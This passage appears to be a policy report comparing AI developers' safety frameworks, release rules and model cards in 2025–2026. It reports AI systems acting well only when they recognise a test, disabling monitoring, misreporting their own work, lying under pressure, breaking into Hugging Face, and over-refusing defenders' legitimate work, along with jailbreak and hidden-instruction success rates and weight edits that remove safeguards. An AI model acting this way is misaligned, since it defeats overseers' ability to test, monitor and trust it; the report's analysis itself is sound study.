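Most of the card dates come from Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, which gives only the date of each model's latest update. For example, it lists 27 June 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although that card had earlier versions. Google may therefore have published a first card for Argon before 13 October. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's approach to the model's safety on 13 October, thirteen days after the partners got access.

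Carbon is the more worrying case because Google's list still had no card for it 26 days after the announcement. Google may have published its results elsewhere or shared them with the partners. The list also had no card for Gemini 4 Neon, which Gray Swan tested in November, but Google may have released that model only later in the month.

Restricted releases now seem to be the weak point in Google's reporting. This could become a legal problem in California if the partners who received these releases count as customers rather than evaluators, because Google would then apparently have had to publish a transparency report by the time they got access. Google's agreements with the partners would show which they were.

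### Meta's move away from open weights by default

Meta built its reputation in AI by releasing models with open weights. Its Llama models had more than a billion downloads, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site that calls Meta the most permissive of the major developers. The site also notes that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the idea that AI could threaten human existence.

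Meta argues that open release lets outsiders inspect a model and find problems that Meta's own staff missed. This is an advantage over a system card, which readers mostly have to take on trust. But users can retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, and Meta can't take it back, so mistakes in testing matter more than they would if Meta could withdraw the model.

Despite LeCun's scepticism, Meta signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 and presented its *Frontier AI Framework* of 2025 as a way of carrying them out. The framework covered cyber, chemical and biological risks from models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones available. Meta released the Llama 4 models in April 2025, two months after the framework's first version.

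On 8 April 2026, Meta launched a new model, Muse Spark. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced a second version of the framework and a safety report on Muse Spark the same day, so Meta was quicker to report on safety than Google had been with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta had rebuilt its AI development from scratch over nine months. The company claimed that it could now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power.

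Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lists five release options: internal deployment, limited deployment, controlled deployment to a percentage of a product's users, closed release and open release. Models must pass harder tests before Meta releases their weights openly. Staff must assume that attackers can retrain the model, and they train it further in dangerous subjects to estimate the most it could do. Meta promises to update the safety report if it later makes a closed model open.

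The framework allows Meta to release a model such as Muse Spark with either open or closed weights, so a decision to keep the weights closed would not show that Meta had found a danger. Commercial motives could explain it equally well. Longterm Wiki puts Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 at $115–135 billion, up from $66–72 billion in 2025, and a company spending that much has good reason not to give the results to competitors. The safety explanation would be convincing if Meta published tests showing that a model was acceptable behind Meta's filters but failed after testers retrained it.

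### What Meta tests for

Meta's 2026 framework adds loss of control to the two areas in the earlier one. Meta looks for failures that would leave it unable to evaluate a model before deployment or monitor it in use. For instance, a model might behave well only when it recognises a test, or it might disable its monitoring software. Meta chose these failures because many of the ways to lose control of a model involve them, and because staff can test for them now.

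For each threat, Meta rates the model's risk before safeguards as moderate or lower, high, or critical. The risk is high if deploying the model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. It is critical if continuing to develop the model could do so, or if the model would uniquely enable the threat and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned deployment. Meta may release a model rated high or critical only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

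Meta's cyber tests begin with simple hacking challenges. If a model has less than a 75% chance of solving the challenges in every category within ten attempts, Meta rates it moderate or lower. Otherwise the rating is provisionally high, and Meta holds the deployment until harder tests are complete. This first test is quite strict, because a model that succeeded on only 13% of single attempts would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had a perfect score on the exercises it was given from Cybench, a benchmark Meta cites as an example of simple challenges.

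For a leading model, the harder tests therefore determine the rating. The rating is high if, for example, the model breaks into a simulated corporate network from start to finish without setting off standard defences, or finds and exploits a critical flaw in popular software. These conditions are concrete, and outsiders could run similar tests. Meta has not published comparable thresholds for large-scale fraud, but promises to set them once its experts have identified the main obstacles that AI could remove.

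The published figures for biological safeguards look more lenient. Meta would require a model above the moderate level to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test called BioTIER, and 40% of the time when testers try to trick it. If the 40% figure applies to each method of attack separately, the model could give unsafe answers to 60% of the disguised requests. If it means the model must respond safely to the same 40% of questions under every method, the standard is stricter. Meta calls the figures illustrative and says it may raise them.

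Some of the wording is weaker at the critical level than at the high one. Models rated high must be protected against theft of their weights, but models rated critical need this protection only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". If anything, the commitment should be firmer for the more dangerous models.

Meta has a useful rule against tuning models to its safety tests. It withholds certain evaluations from the teams that train the models, which reduces the problem that arose with OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face incident.

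Before a controlled deployment, in which Meta tries a more capable model on a percentage of users, the company carries out a preliminary assessment and addresses any increased risk. The full report comes only with the later closed or open release, so a model could be in very wide use before the public has a report on it. One per cent of an app with a billion users is ten million people, far more than Anthropic's or Google's groups of cybersecurity partners.

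### Who can stop a release

Google has not named the governance function that accepts or rejects the remaining risk, published its membership or stated how it relates to the chief executive. The company says it has a "well-established and comprehensive internal governance structure" that includes legal, compliance and safety reviews, with procedures for escalating problems. The framework covers this structure in one paragraph. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new version an improvement overall but its governance section thin.

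Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute could not identify a body able to halt a deployment without the executives' approval, and they recommended an executive risk officer and an independent audit. Google's staff may know who decides, but an outsider can't tell whether the governance function is a committee that has blocked launches or a group of managers who all want the product to ship.

Meta's framework is more specific about who decides. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the model's risk level. One of them then decides whether to ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the deployment. The director reports to the Chief AI Officer, and another passage requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment. The director can therefore object, but the Chief AI Officer can probably overrule the objection.

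If a Meta model broke into the simulated corporate network a week before launch, the director could demand stronger filters, and a company-wide launch review would have to confirm they were in place. The framework doesn't specify what would happen if the reviewers thought the filters inadequate and the Chief AI Officer disagreed. Meta's board oversees product and regulatory compliance, but the governance section gives it no express power to block a particular model. OpenAI's board, by contrast, can reverse its leadership's decisions.

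Meta's answer is better than Google's in that outsiders know whom to hold responsible. It also reveals a conflict of interest, because an executive who has to approve a launch can avoid a difficult decision by assigning a lower risk level. A separate person or body should set the rating. Each company could show that its system works by describing a case in which someone used it to delay a release.

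### Why Meta rose in the AI Safety Index

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 ranking, and its overall grade rose from a D to a D+. The institute credited Meta with describing risks and threat scenarios in more detail and with rewarding outsiders who report flaws linked to catastrophic risk.

Meta's change in rank exaggerates its improvement. If the institute rounded grades in December as it did in July, Meta's D in December meant a score of at least 1.0. Meta would have come fourth in July even with that score, because xAI and Z.ai fell below it, and Z.ai took fifth place with only 0.88.

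The reviewers still wanted Meta to make its thresholds measurable and have its framework audited. The cyber figures partly meet the first request, but much of the framework relies on whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat, and Meta decides what is substantial. The reviewers also judged the industry's work on existential safety, including Meta's new provisions on loss of control, entirely inadequate. They count both Meta and Google DeepMind among the companies that have weakened earlier promises to pause.

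The reviewers criticised Meta's conduct towards dissent more than its whistleblowing policy, which scored reasonably well. They thought Meta had undermined the policy with its non-disparagement agreement and other suppression of dissent. In its 2026 framework, Meta promises a new procedure for reporting breaches, with anonymous reports and protection from retaliation. However, every report would ultimately go to the Chief AI Officer, the director and Meta's own governance staff. An employee who thought a model had been released too early would be complaining to the people who had approved it. Meta could fix this by also sending such reports to the board or an outside auditor.

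## xAI: warnings about AI risk and the release of Grok

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has called AI an existential threat and more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 he reportedly supported slowing its development. Yet xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. By contrast, Meta published a safety framework despite its chief AI scientist's scepticism about AI risk.

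Grok is a chatbot that can also produce images and video. xAI has built it into X, Musk's social network, where its output can spread quickly. The company now operates as SpaceXAI and belongs to Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which went public in June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

### The numerical limits

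xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), from February of that year, left its limits blank but suggested some values. One was a score of 15% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% in their own specialities. Another was 65% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge. In May xAI missed its own deadline for the final version, as Wiggers (2025) reported in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*.

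xAI (2025) published the finished Risk Management Framework on 20 August. It contained two limits, neither of them from the draft:

- Restricted questions. Working with the biosecurity group SecureBio, xAI wrote a set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A deployed system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones.
- Dishonesty. The MASK benchmark compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. A deployed system had to be dishonest less than half the time.

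At the end of December, xAI (2025) renamed the document the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework and kept both limits. It listed several other benchmarks without setting limits for them. These included the two biology tests from the draft, the Cybench hacking exercises, and BioLP-bench, in which a model must find the mistake in a laboratory protocol.

The first limit applied to how often the safeguards failed, and the second to the model's tendency to lie. Neither was a capability threshold as OpenAI and Google use the term, so a far more capable Grok could have passed both without stronger safeguards, as long as it refused and lied at the same rates as before.

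The limits were also generous. A model that answered 4% of restricted questions would pass the limit of 1 in 20. If a user rephrased a question 20 times, and each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, the user would have about a 56% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower or higher, but the limit gives little protection against a persistent user. A model that lied under pressure 49% of the time would have passed the MASK limit. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on AI Lab Watch's newsletter, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment in any case.

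### Why reviewers called the limits "effectively non-binding"

A limit of 1 in 20 leaves much less room for argument than Google's phrase "severe harm". But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure at xAI linking a breach to a deployment decision. They also found no defined decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body, so if a model had failed on MASK, nobody in particular would have been required to stop the launch.

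The December framework supports their reading. xAI called the two limits its "risk acceptance criteria" for deployment, which suggests that a model over the limit should not be released. But later in the document, it wrote that the expected benefits of a release might outweigh the risks a benchmark had identified. Its example was a model with dangerous cyber abilities that would help trusted defenders more than attackers. That is a sensible case for a restricted release, but xAI did not limit the exception to those. It also said it "may" temporarily shut down a running system that made a catastrophe materially more likely. This may be what METR counted as a condition for halting deployment.

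The limits did little to constrain xAI in an early case. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 26 August, six days after the framework. According to the LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI argued that the coding model's MASK results were not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The post points out that the framework made no exception for coding models. If the model was over the limit, as this objection implies, xAI set aside its own criterion within a week. xAI's reasoning is also weak, because it acknowledged in the card that customers could use the model for general chat, and because a coding agent that lies about its work can do plenty of damage.

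xAI (2026) replaced the framework again on 30 June, after the reviewers had finished collecting evidence.

| Version | Numerical limits | Rule on release |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | Examples only: 15% on the virology test, 65% on WMDP-Bio | Adequate safeguards before general release |
| August 2025 | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions answered; dishonest less than half the time on MASK | Both limits are criteria for deployment |
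| December 2025 | The same two | The same criteria, but benefits may outweigh a benchmark's risks |
| June 2026 | None | Evaluations come before public release; xAI proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable |

xAI's new rule on release is firmer than the old one. The company also added harmful manipulation to its list of risks. It now aims to protect its models from state-sponsored thieves, while in December it claimed only that it could stop a motivated non-state group. Much of the new wording follows the EU's Code of Practice.

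But xAI has removed the figures and does not explain why in the document. It refers to thresholds and risk tiers without publishing any, although the Code asks signatories for measurable tiers. xAI may have given them to the European Commission privately. Reviewers had complained that xAI had limits but no rule connecting them to a release. xAI has since added that rule, but outsiders cannot see the limits it relies on. The published version also does not identify who decides whether a risk is acceptable.

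### What xAI published with each Grok

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, the same day as the framework and about six weeks after the model's release. xAI had therefore put its best model on sale before it had a final framework. It has since become much quicker, though not consistently.

| Model | Release | Safety documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Card dated 20 August 2025 |
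| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | Card dated 14 July 2026 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | Card dated the same day; revised on 17 August |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | Short safety section in the announcement, with no link to a card |

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the release date for Grok 4.5. By then California's SB 53 required a transparency report at or before the release of a new frontier model, so a card six days later looks like a breach unless xAI had published the information elsewhere. The same question applies to Grok 4.7, since SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes a new and larger base model. xAI's *Trust & Safety* page says the company publishes detailed cards for each of its frontier models. A card for Grok 4.7 may exist, but the announcement does not mention one.

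SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is substantial, and xAI deserves some credit for it. It reports several results that got worse. Grok 4.6 complied with 3.9% of attacks in StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test, up from 1.5% for Grok 4.5, and its dishonesty rate on a modified version of MASK rose from 0.67% to 1.90%. On xAI's own collection of standard jailbreaks, however, compliance fell from 0.73% to 0.04%. xAI also gave a version without safeguards to outside evaluators, whom it doesn't name, and says they confirmed its findings on cyber ability.

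The card's claim about biology is harder to defend. xAI writes that Grok 4.6 "scores below the FAIF safety thresholds" on dual-use knowledge, which is useful for both research and weapons. FAIF, the June framework, contains no such thresholds, so readers can't tell what limits the model scored below. Without safeguards, the model scored 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test and 90.0% on WMDP-Bio, above the draft's example limits of 15% and 65%. xAI never adopted those limits, and the tests may have used different formats, so the comparison doesn't show that Grok 4.6 is unsafe.

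xAI's latest model cards no longer cover some risks that matter more for recent models. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, reported that the model almost never answered plainly harmful chat requests. As an agent, however, it violated the policy in 30% of cases on AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks that involve tools. Attackers who hid instructions in the material it was working on succeeded 33% of the time. xAI sells Grok 4.5 and 4.6 mainly as agents, yet neither model's card gives results for those two tests. The company's own hacking test covers part of what they measure.

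xAI treats automated AI research differently from its larger rivals. The Index's reviewers complained that it had no data on this. The two newer cards now have some, under headings such as "R&D enablement", and xAI presents the results as a selling point. An early version of Grok 4.6 spent five hours trying to speed up its own chat service and tested 297 possible changes. It proposed seven, and three now run in the live product. The gains were small, at 1.5% and 3.1% for the two stages of producing an answer. Still, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all set thresholds for this ability, and the June framework does not list it among the main risks.

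### The sexualised images

xAI had a public warning about Grok's image features by May 2025, when Wiggers mentioned a recent report that Grok would digitally undress women in photographs on request. Around the end of that year, X users began doing this on a large scale, and Grok posted the results in public replies. The Index's reviewers cite reports that people used Grok to "nudify" others, including minors, and that it produced large quantities of child sexual abuse material.

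On 9 January 2026 X limited Grok's image generation in replies to paying subscribers, who could still make the pictures. About five days later X announced that it would stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok's account to edit real people into revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, had opened a formal investigation of X. The European Commission opened one later that month.

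Once xAI decided to act, it moved from a partial limit to a broader one in less than a week. The delay before that is much more damaging to its record. There was no obvious technical reason to offer the feature to everyone, and xAI could have restricted it at any time after the warning in May. It acted when governments were already intervening, so the episode is poor evidence that its own monitoring works. In the December framework, xAI had described Grok's presence on X as a safety advantage because staff could watch public conversations and respond rapidly.

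A published safeguard had not prevented the harm either. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) described input filters that rejected requests for child sexual abuse material, but the filters may have covered only the text model. Newer cards report that Grok 4.5 and 4.6 complied with 0.0% of such requests in tests, which offers limited reassurance for the same reason. Grok 4.6 produces only text, so its result does not cover the image tools.

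On 22 January, after the broader limit, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) still rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable". The organisation, which reviews technology for families, tested the mobile app, the website and the account on X, and found poor age verification and failing content moderation. Some of its tests may predate the new limits. SpaceX later listed Grok's "spicy" mode as a risk in the filing for its share sale, according to Edser's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk*. The company continued to offer the mode. Litigation was still under way in August, when a headline collected in NewsNow's *Grok News* referred to a court document about sexual prompts.

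Neither of the numerical limits then in force concerned images, so a company could have met both and still released the tool.

### The case for truth-seeking and fewer refusals

xAI's defence has two parts. Musk describes Grok as "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors, and the company argues that excessive refusals are themselves dangerous.

Truthfulness is a safety property, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model reported its own actions inaccurately. xAI has a good result in this area. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) describes an internal test of whether an agent claims to have done work it did not do. Grok 4.5 scored 84%, compared with 65% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 59% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Grok 4.5 also made slightly fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.5 when answering questions.

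Other results fit the slogan less well. Grok 4.5 favoured one side of a contentious issue, or gave an opinion where it should have stayed neutral, in 20.4% of cases. xAI published no Grok 4.6 figure for this or for false claims about completed work. The newer model's rate of unsupported claims was 1.7%, up from 0.98%. Edser also recalls a period when Grok repeatedly brought up South African racial politics, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Truth-seeking also does nothing to prevent misuse, since a truthful answer about making a pathogen is more dangerous than a false one.

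The argument about refusals is stronger. In a post on biology, SpaceXAI writes that blocking routine work can weaken the early detection of outbreaks, a risk it considers "equally serious" to helping an attacker. Refusals do cause harm, and developers rarely measure it. But most refusals only delay a researcher, whereas one successful biological attack could kill many people. The two risks could be equal only if refusals were common and hard to get around. Giving vetted scientists wider access would remove much of the conflict, and xAI already does something similar in cybersecurity, where only invited partners can use Grok 4.7's attack abilities.

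xAI's figures suggest that a model can refuse dangerous requests without refusing many harmless ones. On the company's hacking test, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of risky requests and refused none of the harmless ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 35.7%. However, xAI wrote the test and uses it to calibrate its own safeguards, so Grok had an advantage over models whose developers had never seen it. The announcement of Grok 4.7 cites an outside test as well, a biosafety benchmark by LatchBio on which the model came top with 62.4%.

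These results are a reason to think that xAI's safeguards have improved since 2025, but they are not evidence of deployment discipline, because the Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cards and the Grok 4.7 announcement contain no example of a result delaying a launch. In the Grok 4.5 card, xAI calls the dishonesty rate "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result", although the same kind of measurement had been a deployment criterion in its framework until two weeks earlier.

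Staff might know of launches that a bad result delayed, or of concerns that managers ignored. One former engineer alleges that xAI fired him after he raised concerns about Grok's safety (Mullick, 2026, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*). The allegation is unproven. If the case reaches court, internal messages about what he reported and how his managers responded could become public.

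## Developers that publish no safety framework: Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba

xAI published numerical limits and later removed them. Four other developers had published no safety framework at all when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence in June 2026: Mistral in France, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba in China. All four have released models with open weights, so they depend heavily on getting the decision right beforehand. DeepSeek left the group on 3 December, when it put a summary of its risk policy on its website. There is no sign that the other three have followed.

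### Three reasons for publishing little

A company may publish no safety framework because it doubts the danger, expects the government to deal with it, or does safety work but discloses little of it.

Of the four developers, Mistral comes closest to disputing the risks of frontier AI. The Index's reviewers found that its leaders consistently play down these risks, sometimes dismiss them, and have set out no strategy for controlling advanced systems. Mistral also scored poorly on safety benchmarks and did not answer the institute's survey.

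Mistral's formal promises don't match that attitude. It signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024, and *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists it among the signatories of the EU's Code. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, a speaker explains that the Code requires a developer whose model poses systemic risk to write a safety framework and give the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. Mistral may therefore have sent the AI Office documents that the public has never seen. The AI Office could confirm whether it has received them.

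The three Chinese companies look more like firms that leave safety to the state. The Index's reviewers thought the companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation, and they described relying entirely on government guidance for highly advanced systems as "complete passivity". Leaving safety to a regulator is reasonable if its rules cover the danger in question, but China's binding rules mostly cover other things.

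There is also evidence of safety work that the companies have not published. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek had quietly assessed its models for frontier risks. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* adds that the Chinese government's caution leads companies to keep such results confidential. The Index's reviewers found that Z.ai had some useful preparation for incidents and some protection against threats from internal deployment. Alibaba has one safety team for the Qwen models and another for the company's wider security.

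| Company | Safety framework | Other safety material |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None known to the public | Little that impressed the Index's reviewers |
| DeepSeek | Summary published on 3 December 2026 | Peer-reviewed safety tests of two older models; a guide to how its models work |
| Z.ai | None known to the public | Cyber scores, a list of software flaws its models have found, and answers to the institute's survey |
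| Alibaba | None known to the public | A free safety filter and some results on misaligned behaviour |

DeepSeek's tests appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) calls DeepSeek the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on its own models' safety risks, and reports its finding that open models are particularly vulnerable to malicious attacks. Alibaba's filter, Qwen3Guard (Qwen, 2025), sorts requests and answers by level of risk. It helps customers who want protection, but an attacker who downloads a Qwen model can leave the filter off.

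### What Chinese rules require

China's rules on generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. Before offering such a service to the public in China, a company must register it with the authorities and test its answers for banned content. Article 4 prohibits, for example, output that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. Separate rules require labels on AI-generated material. American federal law has no compulsory step before a public launch.

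China's registration check doesn't test for most of the dangers that safety frameworks cover. A model can refuse to answer every forbidden political question and still be able to break into a company's network. The registration rules set no capability thresholds for hacking or weapons. They also apply only to services for the Chinese public, so a company can use a model internally or post its weights without going through the same check. According to CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Calls for Greater Transparency in China’s Growing AI Oversight* (2025), researchers from DeepSeek and Alibaba found that the system was growing fast but remained opaque to developers, and that its exemptions for open-source AI could create risks if nobody monitored them.

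Open weights also undermine the content controls that the Chinese government cares about most. In October 2026 the company Interpretic AI put 113 politically sensitive questions in Chinese to an Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-27B. Another language model classified 98 of the answers as censored. After Interpretic edited the weights, the number fell to 4, as the community site anoni.net reports in *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026). Nobody had reproduced these figures by 1 November. Interpretic distributes the edited model, so if the figures are right, anyone can now download a version of Qwen without much of the censorship that the law required Alibaba to build in.

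In 2025 a standards body linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China warned that open-sourcing models makes them harder to repair and helps criminals train "malicious models", tech360.tv reports. The warning appeared in the body's AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance for the industry. By July 2026 policy analysts thought regulation might be about to change, according to *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026).

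Voluntary Chinese frameworks come closer to Western ones. In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other companies signed a set of AI Safety Commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers very similar to international industry pledges. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, goes further by testing models for frontier risks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) describes the latest round of this work. The laboratory has covered dangers that the registration rules do not cover, such as deception and self-replication. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits, but a red line stops a release only if the developer agrees to be bound by it.

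### One judgement before release

A developer that posts a model's weights can't tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model later, so it needs more reliable tests before release than the developer of a hosted model does. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose there is a 5% chance that the tests have missed a dangerous ability. On a hosted service, the developer might notice the misuse and block it after a month. With open weights, the ability stays available until defenders have adapted, which might take two years. The expected exposure is 0.05 months for the hosted model (0.05 × 1) and 1.2 months for the open one (0.05 × 24). To match the hosted model's exposure, the open developer would have to cut the chance of a miss from 5% to about 0.2%, and few tests of AI models are anywhere near that reliable.

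Filters and user monitoring also stay behind on the developer's servers. A model's training to refuse harmful tasks does come with the weights, but Interpretic's experiment suggests how easily someone can edit out trained behaviour. Copies also spread quickly. The Hugging Face page for Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* lists 410,074 downloads in a month, 37 compressed versions and three retrained ones, and deleting the page would not remove any of these copies.

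According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, DeepSeek's new policy is to assess open-weight releases separately from its website and API, and to test every model it intends to open with the hosted service's protective filters removed. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares the model with other developers' models and assigns it to a tier, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

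| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight models | Pass the relevant safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight models, but below the frontier models that companies offer only under their own control | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, stronger safeguards and approval by its ethics committee |
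| L3 | At least equal to the frontier models | Committee approval, and a written internal record showing a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

If the risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of a Chinese news site. The committee has at least seven members from management and from teams including security, law and product. It can invite outside experts but doesn't have to.

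DeepSeek's policy is better than nothing, and it is more specific than Google's about who approves a release. Its main weakness is that a model's tier depends on what rivals have released. If Z.ai releases a more dangerous model, a DeepSeek model can fall from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer, and it then no longer needs the committee's approval. DeepSeek also keeps the record of the safety margin inside the company, so outsiders can't check an L3 decision unless DeepSeek shows them where its red lines are.

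DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out months before the policy, shows how much a model's level under the policy depends on the choice of tests. In DeepSeek's own results, the model matched American models that were about two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it in April 2026, partly on questions that had never been public, and estimated that it was about eight months behind. It solved an estimated 32% of CAISI's hacking exercises, based on a sample, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71%. With those results, it would not have reached L3 for cyber. By August, though, Z.ai was reporting that a newer version of V4 Pro scored 83.3% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6%, so if DeepSeek used that benchmark alone, 0.3 percentage points would separate L2 from L3.

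A release decision should consider a model's safeguards as well as its capabilities. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that V4 Pro's safeguards still had a serious weakness that was publicly known from the previous model. DeepSeek could have learned of it from social media before releasing V4 Pro. A release process that allowed test results to stop a launch should have caught it.

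### Z.ai's two-week delay

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back its weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. At first only selected security partners could use it, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said this was the first time, to their knowledge, that a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying open weights. The article also lists the protections Z.ai added: screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks, which is the only one of the three included in the released weights.

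Outsiders can check Z.ai's response to risk here, because the company changed both the release date and the list of users. But it announced the length of the delay before the review had finished, and then released the weights on schedule. The GLM-5.3 page reports cyber scores and gives detailed instructions for running the model, but it includes neither safeguard results nor the partners' findings. A short report on the two weeks would help show whether Z.ai would have waited longer if the review had found something alarming.

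Z.ai was also partly responsible for the danger. On GLM-5.3's page, the company calls the model's cyber ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. But Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise, so the company must have expected the ability to improve, though the speed may have surprised it.

GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above the 83% that Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored in April. The two companies may have run the test differently, and Mythos-class models remain much stronger at turning flaws into attacks. On ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 such tasks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 within six hours, compared with 247 for Fable 5 and 293 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, by the end of August anyone could download a model that matched the CyberGym score of one Anthropic had shared only with chosen defenders in April.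 *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with the lasting ones at Anthropic and OpenAI, which require organisations to register before using the models that are best at attacks.

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, has chosen a different compromise. It restricted some abilities in the public version of its M4 model and offers them separately to a few Chinese research institutions, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. This could preserve much of the benefit of open release, provided users can't restore the missing abilities by retraining the model. MiniMax would need to test for that before posting the weights.

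Alibaba has not released the weights of its newest flagship model, Qwen4-Max, unlike those of earlier flagships (Stan (2026), *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Like Meta's move away from open weights, this is weak evidence that the company is concerned about safety, because Alibaba sells access to the model for $1.50 per million input tokens.

### The case against frontier-risk policies

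People who oppose safety frameworks often argue that no AI model has caused a catastrophe, and that a framework diverts money from harms people already suffer to events that may never happen. They also argue that a model that explains a virus or finds a bug adds little to textbooks, search engines and the scanning tools hackers have used for years.

Events in 2026 have largely answered this question for cyberattacks. OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face in July, and researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, some in the Linux kernel, which human experts have examined for decades. Comparison with existing tools is also a poor guide when the tools change so quickly. GLM-5.3 completed 130 ExploitGym tasks, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2,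 released two months earlier.

The objection is stronger in biology. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its risky biology and hacking tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that the testers couldn't finish the cyber benchmark (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). That shows GLM-5.2 will help, but not whether its help would get a novice through months of difficult laboratory work. Developers' own assessments of that question depend heavily on expert judgement. The objection also has some force for any model clearly weaker than one people can already download, which is the reasoning behind DeepSeek's L1 tier.

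Another argument is that the dangers are real but openness is the best protection against them. DeepSeek argues that open weights support research and economic innovation, improve transparency and strengthen society's defences. Z.ai wrote that a world with open attack surfaces "must also have an open shield". On this view, closed models let a few companies decide who may defend themselves.

The best example supporting this argument is Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's models. Commercial American models refused to help, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 (SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026)). The victim of an attack needs help within hours and may not have time to apply for vetted access. American developers could meet much of this need by approving defenders in advance, but until they do so widely, open weights have an advantage.

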